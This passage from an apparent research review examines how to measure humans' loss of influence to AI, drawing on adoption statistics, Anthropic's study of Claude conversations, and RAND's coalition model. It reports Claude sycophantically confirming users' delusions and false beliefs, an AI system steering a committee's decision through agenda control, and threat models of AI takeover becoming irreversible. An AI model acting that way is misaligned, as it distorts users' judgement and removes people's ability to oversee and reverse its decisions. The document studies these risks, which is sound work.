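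In February 2026 the OECD (2026) added the OECD.AI Index, which scores how far its members have carried out its recommendation on AI. The OECD estimates missing values and combines 28 indicators from five policy areas: research, the wider conditions for AI, regulation, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. A country could therefore raise its score by spending more on research, even if its firms and ministries didn't change how they used AI.

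### OECD data on firms and individuals

The OECD's main adoption figures come from two databases on information and communication technology (ICT): *ICT Access and Usage by Businesses* (59 indicators) and *ICT Access and Usage by Households and Individuals* (92 indicators). The OECD collects results from national surveys for countries such as the United States, Japan and Australia, and copies Eurostat's published figures for 26 other members. National statistical institutes collect Eurostat's business data every year with a model questionnaire (Eurostat, 2025).

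The OECD (2026) reported in January that 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 14.2% in 2024 and 8.7% in 2023. The rate was 52.0% for large firms and 17.4% for small ones. Among individuals, 36.8% used generative AI in 2025, according to OECD data cited by ITIF (2026), a US think tank. Three-quarters of students used it, compared with 41.1% of employed people and 12.5% of retired and other inactive people.

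The OECD's rate for firms is very close to the 20.0% that Eurostat published for the EU. Both figures come largely from the same surveys, because the OECD gets its data for most countries from Eurostat, so the OECD's rate doesn't independently confirm Eurostat's.

The OECD's business database does not list three OECD members, Chile, Costa Rica and Israel, though its database on individuals does. Neither database includes China or India. The business figures also exclude financial services and firms with fewer than ten employees, so a furniture shop with six staff would not count even if an AI agent ran all its ordering.

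A less obvious problem is that some of the figures are old. The OECD's chart of AI use in "2025 (or most recent)" uses 2023 figures for Canada, Japan and Switzerland and 2024 figures for Brazil and Korea. The overall rate more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, so Japan could look far behind Finland partly because its figure is two years older.

### The incidents monitor

The OECD also uses news reports to track harm from AI. Each day, according to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a company called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles and groups those about the same event. Language models then pick out the events in which AI caused harm, which the OECD calls incidents, and those in which it plausibly could, which the OECD calls hazards.

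The models classify both the whole event and each article about it, and the final label is the one that fits the majority of the articles. If a model first labels an event an incident but two of its three articles describe only a hazard, the event becomes a hazard. Another model writes the summary and fills in details such as the country and the people affected. The OECD does not verify the reports and expects them to cover only a subset of all incidents. Its methodology gives two different averages for the number of incidents and hazards found each day, around 10 and around 30.

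Trends in the monitor need careful interpretation because the OECD introduced this method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older events. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall even when the number of reports about it rises. If privacy accounted for 20 of 100 reports one year and 30 of 300 the next, its share would fall from 20% to 10%.

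The bigger limitation for studying human influence is that an event counts as an incident only if it causes harm and somebody reports it. Suppose the furniture retailer stops letting its employees overrule the refund agent. Journalists are unlikely to write about the change, and it may not have harmed any customers yet. Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns many small steps like this, so a steady count of incidents would be very weak evidence that people were keeping their influence.

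### The 2026 AI Index

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition. Its nine chapters cover research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and governance, and public opinion. The economy chapter contains the main adoption figures, nearly all of which come from other sources.

| Subject | Source |
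|---|---|
| AI use by organisations, including agents | A survey by the consultancy McKinsey |
| Generative AI use by individuals | The Real-Time Population Survey |
| AI use by country | Microsoft |
| Automation and augmentation | Anthropic's records of Claude conversations |
| Demand for AI skills | Lightcast's job advertisements, LinkedIn |

Stanford HAI's highlights include two figures for adoption of generative AI in the United States, drawn from different sources. The first is 53% after three years, a quicker start than personal computers or the internet made, and comes from a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The second is 28.3%, Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025, which ranks the country 24th in the world. Readers who see the two together could easily mistake the 53% for a world average that the United States falls well short of.

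The highlights also contain a copying error, giving the share of organisations that use generative AI as 70% instead of the 79% in the main text. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* (2025) confirms the 79%.

Stanford HAI uses Anthropic's data on the automated share of Claude conversations in 2025 to conclude that automated use is becoming more common. Its discussion does not mention a change of classifier, which Appel and colleagues tested and found to account for four percentage points of the rise up to August.

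The economy chapter again relies on McKinsey for its data on agents. In nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of respondents said their organisation had got past trials and was expanding its use of agents. The highest rate was 24%, for software engineering at technology companies. Even in IT, about two-thirds reported no use of agents. These answers date from summer 2025, so they are a poor guide to the use of agents at the end of 2026.

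The chapter reports that 1.7% of US job advertisements in public administration listed AI skills in 2025, up from 1.2% the year before. This gives some indication of whom public bodies want to hire, but doesn't show which public decisions AI now shapes.

The chapter includes evidence on how easily people could stop using AI. In a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US users said how much money they would accept to give up all generative AI for a month. The median rose from $3.40 in 2025 to $11.40 in early 2026, while the average reached $125. The typical user would apparently still give it up for a small sum, while a minority would want far more. An organisation might find it harder to stop than these figures suggest, because its competitors would keep using AI.

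### Where the 88% comes from

The AI Index's best-known adoption figure is that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025. It comes from McKinsey's yearly survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). Between 25 June and 29 July 2025, 1,993 people in 105 countries took part online. McKinsey counted an organisation as a user if the respondent reported regular use of AI in at least one of 11 business functions, such as marketing, manufacturing and human resources. It weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP.

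The 88% is therefore a share of respondents. Stanford HAI's highlights describe it as a share of organisations, but two colleagues at the same company could both have answered the survey.

Changes in definition also make the long-term trend less reliable. Stanford HAI plots a single line for the rate, which rose from 20% in 2017 to 88% in 2025, but Singla and colleagues note that McKinsey changed the definition of use three times over those years. To count as a user in 2017, an organisation had to use AI in a core part of its business or at scale. From 2020 it had to have adopted AI in one function, and in 2025 it had to use AI regularly in one. The last rise, from 78% to 88%, coincided with the latest change.

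The OECD's rate for the same year is less than a quarter of McKinsey's.

| | McKinsey, as used in the AI Index | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for 2025 | 88% | 20.2% |
| Unit | Respondents | Firms |
| Coverage | Organisations of all sizes in 105 countries | Firms with at least ten employees in OECD countries with data |
| What counts as use | Regular use in at least one of 11 functions | In most countries, use of any technology on Eurostat's list |
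| Who collects the data | A consultancy, through an online survey | Mostly national statistical offices |

Company size explains part of the gap between the McKinsey and OECD rates. In McKinsey's survey, 38% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, whereas most firms in any country are small. But the OECD's rate for large firms is 52.0%, so even if every McKinsey respondent had worked for a typical large firm, size would account for only about 32 of the 68 percentage points.

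Much of the rest probably comes from who chooses to answer, since people who work with AI have more reason to complete a survey about it. The OECD had a similar problem when it surveyed small and medium-sized firms through online platforms. Inc. Arabia reports that 61% of these firms used AI, while the OECD's own database has 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones. The surveyed firms were more familiar with digital tools, but the questions also differed, so the sample may not explain the whole gap.

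The OECD's figure is clearly the better measure of the share of firms that use AI. McKinsey's survey is more useful for following what large and interested companies do next, as its 2026 results show. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June and put regular use at 89%, one point higher than the year before. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share who reported expanding their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% over the same period. Regular use has almost no room left to rise, so it barely moved while large companies were handing more work to agents.

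### Delegated decisions and human oversight

Neither the OECD's adoption figures nor those in the AI Index's economy chapter show how many decisions organisations leave to AI, or how often a person reviews them. The national surveys mostly don't collect this. *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a presentation at a symposium of the ITU, a United Nations agency, lists the AI topics that the surveys cover for businesses: which technologies they use, for what purpose, how they acquired them, why they don't use AI, whether they process data on individuals, and what they do to prevent bias. Answers about bias don't show how much a firm delegates, since it could check its refund agent for bias and still let it decide every case without human review.

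McKinsey's survey comes closer. In it, Tinkoff and colleagues asked how far organisations used agents, but not whether a person approves each step. They also asked whether organisations had determined how and when a model's output needs a "human in the loop". The furniture retailer could truthfully say yes if it had decided that no refund under $500 needs human review. A firm that answers yes has a rule, but the rule may require very little review.

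Some of McKinsey's results also go out of date quickly. The 2026 AI Index reports that a third of organisations expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, but it doesn't include the outcome. When Tinkoff and colleagues asked a year later, 14% of respondents at organisations using AI reported a reduction.

The sources also have a commercial interest in AI adoption. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, and Microsoft and Anthropic sell it. Stanford HAI is independent of them, but it can't correct their samples or add questions they didn't ask. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) acknowledges that the ability to measure and manage AI is advancing more slowly than AI's capabilities.

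Both compilations are still useful. The OECD's business database goes back to 2005, long before most AI surveys began, and it saves researchers from having to reconcile dozens of national questionnaires themselves. The AI Index gathers material from companies, universities and pollsters for readers who would never look up the originals. Because it names its sources, those readers can also trace a number back to its origin, as with the 88%.

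The OECD also has the advantage of writing the model survey on which its two usage databases are based. National offices can draw on this survey when they design their own questions. If the OECD added a question on whether a person approves an AI system's decisions before they take effect, comparable answers could eventually come from dozens of countries. Each national office would still have to agree to ask it, and the businesses would have to know the answer.

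## Attempts to measure lost influence directly

Asking firms whether a person approves an AI system's decisions would improve the data on delegation, but more delegation doesn't necessarily reduce human influence. The furniture retailer's manager might use AI to compare suppliers that nobody had time to study before, or might follow an AI recommendation that nobody at the firm understands. Either use would raise the same adoption figure. A few researchers have therefore tried to measure lost influence directly.

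### Situational disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?*, from January 2026, is the first large-scale study of this kind. Two of its four authors also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

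The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could distort their beliefs by wrongly convincing them that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could distort their value judgment by pressuring them, without their noticing, into putting economic needs above the forest. Or it could distort their action by drafting a public comment that fails to express their position, even though they still understand the facts and know what they care about.

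The word "situational" means that the definition takes a person's circumstances as given. A prisoner who understands their position and acts on their own values is not situationally disempowered, while a millionaire who has been deceived may be. The definition therefore covers much less than human influence, which includes the ability to shape institutions. In principle, a whole population could be free of situational disempowerment and still have no say in how it is governed.

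Deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about their own health. This control creates the potential for disempowerment, but any harm depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest. A user's real values are rarely clear from a chat, so the study mainly measures disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

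### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Each conversation received a separate rating of none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of potential.

| Potential | Example of moderate | Example of severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude supports a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion | The user asks Claude whether they are a good person | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance |
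| Action distortion | The user regularly asks what to do about significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis.

The data were 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for potential harm and, where that potential was moderate or severe, checked for signs of actual harm. The researchers then used Clio's method to group descriptions of similar behaviour.

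The study validated the model's ratings by comparing them with human ratings on a test set. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Several of the study's results count conversations rated moderate or severe, so one-level errors between mild and moderate can change those results. The first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential or amplifying factors, so the study missed at least a tenth of them.

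Small error rates can also distort the measured rate of a rare category. Suppose five conversations in 10,000 are severe, and the classifier finds all five but wrongly labels three others as severe. The measured rate would be eight in 10,000, and more than a third of the flagged conversations would be mistakes. A hand check of a few hundred conversations could hardly detect an error rate that small. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise estimates.

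### What the ratings showed

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and severe potential for distorted actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Severe vulnerability was much more common, at about one in 300.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential. They expect rates to vary between assistants, because models behave differently and attract different users, so the calculation illustrates scale and does not estimate harm from ChatGPT or any other product.

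Rates were far higher in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate for software development was below 1%, but software made up about 40% of all conversations, so the overall rate depends heavily on how much people use Claude.ai for code. As coding moves to agent products, the rate in chat could rise even if personal conversations stay the same.

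The groups of similar conversations illustrate the ratings. In one, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, received exact wording and instructions on when to send it, and came back for the next message. In another, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were following them. Reality distortion came mostly from Claude agreeing too readily, and much less often from invented facts. Users usually asked for the judgment or script themselves and seldom objected to it.

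A classifier that reads only one side of a dispute has limited evidence. If a user describes a partner's behaviour and Claude calls it abusive, the transcript may not show whether Claude distorted the user's view or helped them see a real danger.

### Potential and actual harm

*Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), Anthropic's web page on the study, has a short description that says the analysis finds how often AI undermines users' judgment. This overstates the evidence, because the main ratings concern how often AI could do so.

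Sharma and colleagues used the classifier to detect actual harm, which they call "actualized" disempowerment, from signs within the same conversation, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. It flagged distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, or roughly 720 and 270 conversations in the sample. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then complained that the words weren't their own. Others had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of these users still held the belief they had acted on.

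Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a likely lower bound, since a person who regrets a message a week later may never tell Claude. They found no actual cases of distorted value judgments in this sample, but people who have adopted someone else's values may not realise it. The rates could also overcount, because a user may regret a message that expressed exactly what they felt if the other person took it badly. Following up with consenting users would give a much better estimate than searching their chats for regret.

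### The trend in user feedback

Sharma and colleagues studied change over time by rating more than 500,000 conversations to which users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

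People who rate conversations are not a random sample of users, and their reasons for rating can change. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 500 contain simple errors and 20 others have disempowerment potential. A better model then eliminates 400 of the errors, and those users no longer leave a rating. The measured rate of disempowerment potential rises from 2% (20 of 1,000) to 3.3% (20 of 600), although the number of such conversations hasn't changed.

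Sharma and colleagues tested whether rates rose only because people were using Claude more for personal matters. Such use did grow, but rates also rose within the riskiest subjects, so it cannot explain the whole increase. The researchers could not rule out that more vulnerable people had started leaving feedback, or that users had become more willing to reveal their problems. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but unfolded over several months, which suggests the new models were not the only cause. Rating a new random sample every few months with the same classifier would resolve much of this uncertainty.

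#### Why users approve

Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds than to conversations in general. Conversations with signs of actually distorted beliefs also got a thumbs up more often than average. The rate for those with signs of distorted actions or value judgments was well below average, partly because regret was one of the signs.

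This is a serious problem for using satisfaction to measure influence. People have reason to be pleased when Claude confirms their false beliefs, so approval can be highest where the distortion is greatest. But the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Some may also have approved because they got good advice and were happy to follow it.

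Developers use people's preferences to train models, so people's approval of disempowering answers could in theory encourage models to give them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and let the preference model choose among them. When it chose more selectively, the share of disempowering answers did not rise much, but it did not fall either, so in this test the preference model gave developers little protection against such answers.

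### From conversations to institutions

Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they could not follow a person across conversations or observe an employer or a government. If a retailer stops letting customers appeal its refund agent's decisions, the customers' chats with Claude may not change. A customer may understand a refusal, object to it and write a complaint that expresses their values, but have nobody to send it to. Conversely, someone who lets Claude write all their messages to a partner may still vote, run a business and overrule the business's AI systems.

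Sharma and colleagues suggest one possible link to the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working without AI, even if the people in them express values that aren't really their own. More and more important work would then reflect values that nobody holds. Testing this would require comparing what people produce with and without AI, and the study contains no such comparison.

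### Decisive coalitions

The research organisation RAND has proposed measuring groups instead. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. Its central concept is the decisive coalition, a set of actors who can together settle an outcome. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive when any one member left. The idea is close to one in Shapley's *Simple Games* (1954), which studies games where every coalition either wins outright or is powerless.

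Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of minimal coalitions, and the composition of minimal coalitions. For a committee that votes yes or no, one can write simple versions of them like this:

human-only share = decisive coalitions made up only of people ÷ all decisive coalitions

minimal size = number of members in the smallest decisive coalition

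human composition = average, over all minimal coalitions, of (people in the coalition ÷ members of the coalition)

Suppose five managers at the furniture retailer decide its refund rules by majority vote. Any three of them can set the rules. There are ten possible groups of three, five of four and one of five, which makes 16 decisive coalitions, of which the ten groups of three are minimal.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. For example, if five managers at a retailer decide by majority vote and two lose their seats because AI takes over their work, any two of the remaining three can decide. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. If the retailer keeps all five managers but gives two AI systems a vote each, a majority is four out of seven. In agenda control, an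 AI system chooses which options people see.

| Committee | Decisive coalitions | Human-only share | Minimal size | Human composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five managers | 16 | 100% | 3 | 100% |
| Three managers | 4 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| Five managers and two AI systems with votes | 64 | 9% | 4 | 71% |
| Five managers, with an AI system choosing the options; only voters counted | 16 | 100% | 3 | 100% |
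| The same committee, with the AI system counted as an actor | 16 | 0% | 4 | 75% |

No single measure is enough. When two managers lose their seats, only the minimal size and the number of coalitions change. When two AI systems gain votes, the minimal size rises, which could look like power spreading out, but the composition shows that people's share of power has fallen. The managers still have a majority in that committee and can win any vote if four of them agree. The human-only share of 9% makes their position look weaker than it is, because it leaves out every coalition in which people and AI systems vote the same way.

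#### How an agenda can decide a vote

The table also shows why agenda control is hard to measure. Suppose the managers rank three options for damaged furniture as follows.

| Managers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Refund | Repair | Store credit |
| Two | Repair | Store credit | Refund |
| One | Store credit | Refund | Repair |

An AI system preparing the meeting puts only two of the three options on the agenda. If it leaves out store credit, refunds beat repairs by three votes to two. If it leaves out refunds, repairs beat store credit by four to one. If it leaves out repairs, store credit beats refunds by three to two. The system can make any of the three options win without having a vote, and the minutes will record a decision made entirely by people.

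If an analyst counts only voters, this committee is identical to the original one. If the analyst also counts the AI system, every decisive coalition includes it, because no option can pass unless the system lists it. The human-only share then falls from 100% to zero. The formulas don't show which count is right, because that depends on whether the managers could add an option themselves and know enough to do so. In RAND's 2026 interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, since people wouldn't know about the options they never saw.

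#### The end state

The model formally defines an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and researchers can measure how far a situation is from that state. But a small shop whose owner decides everything also fits this description, so researchers would need to check who belongs to the coalition before concluding that people had lost power to AI rather than to other people.

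The definition allows the end state to be temporary, since an owner can sell the shop or appoint a board. Boudreaux expects it to be irreversible for reasons outside the voting rule. AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations also assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The retailer could test this by switching off its refund agent for a week and seeing whether employees can settle the complaints.

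#### Data for the model

To apply the model to real institutions, researchers would need to know who takes part in each kind of decision, what rule combines their choices, who can veto the result, and which options AI systems removed beforehand. They would have to repeat this over time, because Moon and Boudreaux are concerned with trends in which no single step looks alarming.

Some of this data exists, such as parliaments' published voting rules and companies' records of who may approve a payment. But these documents only show formal authority, while agenda control concerns real authority. Neither AI developers' usage logs nor official business surveys record which options an AI system left out. No organisation seems to collect the full set of data across firms or governments, and Moon and Boudreaux note that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking the erosion of human decision-making.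 As of June 2026, Boudreaux and his colleagues were still developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making.

In the interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. A firm could collect these numbers much more easily than it could map its coalitions. But a fall in overrides is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, because the system may be making fewer mistakes or employees may have stopped checking.

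### Influence in a randomised experiment

Researchers can measure influence over a choice more directly if they control what the AI recommends. Anthropic's experiment with 50 analysts, who followed their agent's randomly assigned preference 86% of the time, did this. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, describe the method. For each of four analytical decisions and a final policy recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know about the coin flip. The effect on a decision between options A and B is:

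influence = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

A result of zero would mean the agent's preference made no difference, and 100 percentage points would mean it settled every choice. The result for the analytical decisions was 72 points. In a further exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on those decisions alone predicted 82% of the analysts' final recommendations to expand or end a programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

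More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. This is strong evidence that interviews and records of who made a decision can miss an AI system's influence. It is weaker evidence of lost human influence, because a good argument may simply have persuaded the analysts. A colleague who argued equally well might have had a similar effect. A comparison group with human advisers would show how much of the influence is specific to AI.

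The method could work inside a firm. The retailer could randomly vary which of two equally good suppliers its AI system lists first, and measure how often the manager chooses the one listed first. Doing the same with choices that could harm someone would be unethical, so such experiments are least suitable for the most important decisions.

### A proposed index and a public dashboard

RAND's model treats AI systems as possible holders of power. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 conference paper by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, focuses on the people and organisations behind those systems. The proposed index would track how power shifts between groups such as technology companies, policymakers, researchers and civil society. The paper focuses on "power over", which the political scientist Robert Dahl defined in 1957 as the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do.

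The index would cover the bases, means, scope and degree of power. An AI company's bases might include its money and computing capacity, and its means might include lobbying or setting the terms on which others can use its models. Scope is the range of matters the company can influence, and degree is how strongly it can influence them. Kim and colleagues include means because earlier measures of power often went wrong by counting only resources.

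The index doesn't exist yet, so it has no data. The paper develops a theory of what to measure, which is the first of ten steps in a standard handbook for building such indices. For the next stage, Kim and colleagues recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see summaries of the group's answers between rounds. The experts would choose the indicators and decide how to combine them, so the result would depend partly on who took part. If most of the experts came from technology companies, for example, the index might give little weight to those companies' lobbying.

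Such an index would be most useful for detecting concentrated power, which *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes as much more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. It could miss a shift in which companies, governments and the public all leave more decisions to AI at the same rate, since the gaps between them might not change.

The public website *Tracking AI Influence* covers gradual disempowerment specifically. It has metrics on AI's role in economic, cultural and social systems, and a feed of recent news about AI in government, business and society. Like the OECD observatory, it is a compilation. Its news feed has the same gap as the OECD's incidents monitor, because journalists rarely report small steps such as an office that stops checking a form. The website also describes its subject as AI's "growing influence", which assumes the direction of change that the indicators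 are supposed to test. A fair test would give equal prominence to figures that could show people gaining influence or taking decisions back.

### Adding interviews and tests to adoption data

Because adoption figures count empowering and disempowering uses alike, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests pairing them with interviews and other social science. If the retailer's records show that an agent settles 80% of complaints, a researcher could ask the service team whether they can reverse its decisions, when they last did, and what happened afterwards. Two firms could have the same 80% figure even though employees at one reverse decisions every week and those at the other have never been told how.

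The post also suggests checking how well people can predict what a system will do. Its writer compares an artist who can produce the image they have in mind with someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results, which is closer to curating. A more extreme example is a remote control for the universe with unlabelled buttons, which gives its owner enormous formal power but very little practical control. At the retailer, researchers could show employees 20 complaints and ask them to predict how the agent would settle each one. Poor predictions would suggest that the team could not steer the agent even with the authority to change its instructions.

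People can leave things out of interviews, as the analysts did when they failed to mention their agent, so the post's proposal to test overseers with planted errors is a useful complement. One reader replied that such tests mostly catch the failures their designers expect and can miss problems in the institution around the overseer. An employee might correctly flag a wrongly refused refund and then see the complaint sit untouched for months, or might notice the error but keep quiet because admitting it could make the firm liable. The employee would pass a test of attention in both cases, so researchers also need to follow what happens after somebody objects.

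## What is missing between adoption data and a measure of influence

Suppose two public offices each decide 1,000 benefit applications a month. In both, an AI system reads the file and recommends a decision, and an officer signs it. Officers in one office spend ten minutes on each case and change 12% of the recommendations, while officers in the other spend twenty seconds and change 0.3%.

The slow office therefore spends about 167 hours a month on review, roughly one full-time job, and changes 120 decisions, while the quick office spends under six hours and changes three. These offices are invented, but US states are starting to use AI in benefits programs. *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (Axios, 2026) reports that Florida lawmakers have budgeted for an AI system to check eligibility for food assistance, and that some states are introducing chatbots to answer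 questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

### Why the two offices look alike

The sources in earlier sections would describe the two offices in the same way.

| Source | What it would record about either office |
|---|---|
| US business survey | Nothing, because it excludes public administration |
| An AI developer's API logs | Similar numbers of requests about benefits, mostly automated |
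| Classifier estimates of human involvement | A person in the loop, if the request mentions the officer |
| Surveys of workers | Officers who use AI every day |
| The OECD's policy database | Any law that requires human review |
| Review records like those that He and colleagues used | A human approval for every decision |

Classifying the officers' role doesn't help either. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five roles for an agent's user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Officers in both offices are approvers, because the system proposes a decision and they accept or change it.

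A legal duty to have a person review each case would also produce identical results in both offices, since both comply in full. Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are among the states building rules for public-sector AI, including system inventories and human review. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* welcomes these rules but argues that they don't establish whether a reviewer can scrutinise anything. Officials may defer more to a system their office bought to save time.

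### What would tell them apart

The obvious difference is the override rate, the share of recommendations that officers change. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six state and county systems, judges whether human oversight is nominal by how often reviewers are recorded rejecting the system's recommendations. By that test, oversight in the quick office is probably nominal.

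But few overrides may only mean that the advice is accurate. If the quick office's system makes three mistakes a month, officers who review its advice perfectly will override it only three times.

Review time has a similar weakness, because twenty seconds may be enough to renew a pension for someone whose circumstances haven't changed. How review time varies is more useful than its average. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers spend longer on more complex work. If officers in the quick office spend twenty seconds each on a simple renewal and a disputed disability claim, they are probably not reading the disability claim.

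Planted errors come closer to measuring review itself, provided that the office withdraws the false cases before they affect anyone. If the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as real ones, the share that officers catch (the catch rate) also gives an estimate of how many real ones get through:

errors that get through = real errors corrected ÷ catch rate − real errors corrected

Suppose each office plants 50 errors. Officers in the quick office catch five, or 10%. At that rate, their three real corrections imply about 30 real errors, of which 27 get through. Officers in the slow office catch 45, or 90%. An audit finds that 90 of their 120 changes corrected a real error, which implies 100 real errors, of which ten get through.

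The other 30 changes in the slow office replaced a right recommendation with a wrong decision. The slow office therefore issues 40 wrong decisions a month. The quick office issues only 27 because it has a better system. People have far more say over individual cases in the slow office, yet applicants get worse decisions there, so a measure of influence shouldn't also be used to measure how well an office works.

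Fifty planted errors also give only a rough estimate. Catching five of them is consistent with a true catch rate of about 3% to 22%, and therefore with roughly 14 to 90 real errors. An office would have to pool several months of results to narrow the range.

The ability to change the system's criteria may matter more than any of these figures. An officer's override changes one case, while a new income threshold changes every case it applies to. Suppose the director of the quick office wrote the criteria, tests them each month and can change them in an afternoon. In the slow office, the vendor set the criteria and takes six months to change them, so the officers keep correcting the same fault by hand. People in the quick office may then have more control over who gets benefits.

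It would also help to know whether each office could work for a month without the system. If an officer needs 45 minutes to decide a case unaided, 1,000 cases take 750 hours, which is the work of nearly five full-time officers. The slow office spends 167 hours on review, less than a quarter of the time it would need to decide the cases unaided. Unless it has kept other trained staff, it depends on the system almost as much as the quick office does, even though its officers review cases carefully.

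### Evidence on nominal and real review

The researcher Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms work in practice as rubber stamps, according to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegation to agents. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output and discount evidence against it. Researchers can measure this bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

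The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a breast-cancer screening study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

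| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study shows that a signature is weak evidence of human influence, even when the signer is an expert doing a familiar task. It doesn't predict error rates in hospitals, because the AI was simulated and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

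Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and the researchers checked whether each estimate was above or below 25%. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI advice, the pathologist's estimate moved across that threshold. In 29 of those cases the pathologist corrected a mistake, and in 38, or about 7% of all assessments, replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The 7% is a share of all assessments, not just those with wrong advice, so it isn't comparable with the mammogram results.

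In the pathology study, time pressure left the rate of giving in to bad advice at about 7% but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. If that holds elsewhere, doubling the time per case might not change how often the quick office's officers give in to bad advice. The pathology result rests on simple descriptive statistics, so it only justifies caution about relying on review time alone.

Automation bias also differs between groups of people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a rate of 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at the US Military Academy. The experiment covered only cases in which people followed incorrect advice. It did not test whether they noticed when the system left something out, such as a supplement that a benefits applicant was entitled to but never heard of.

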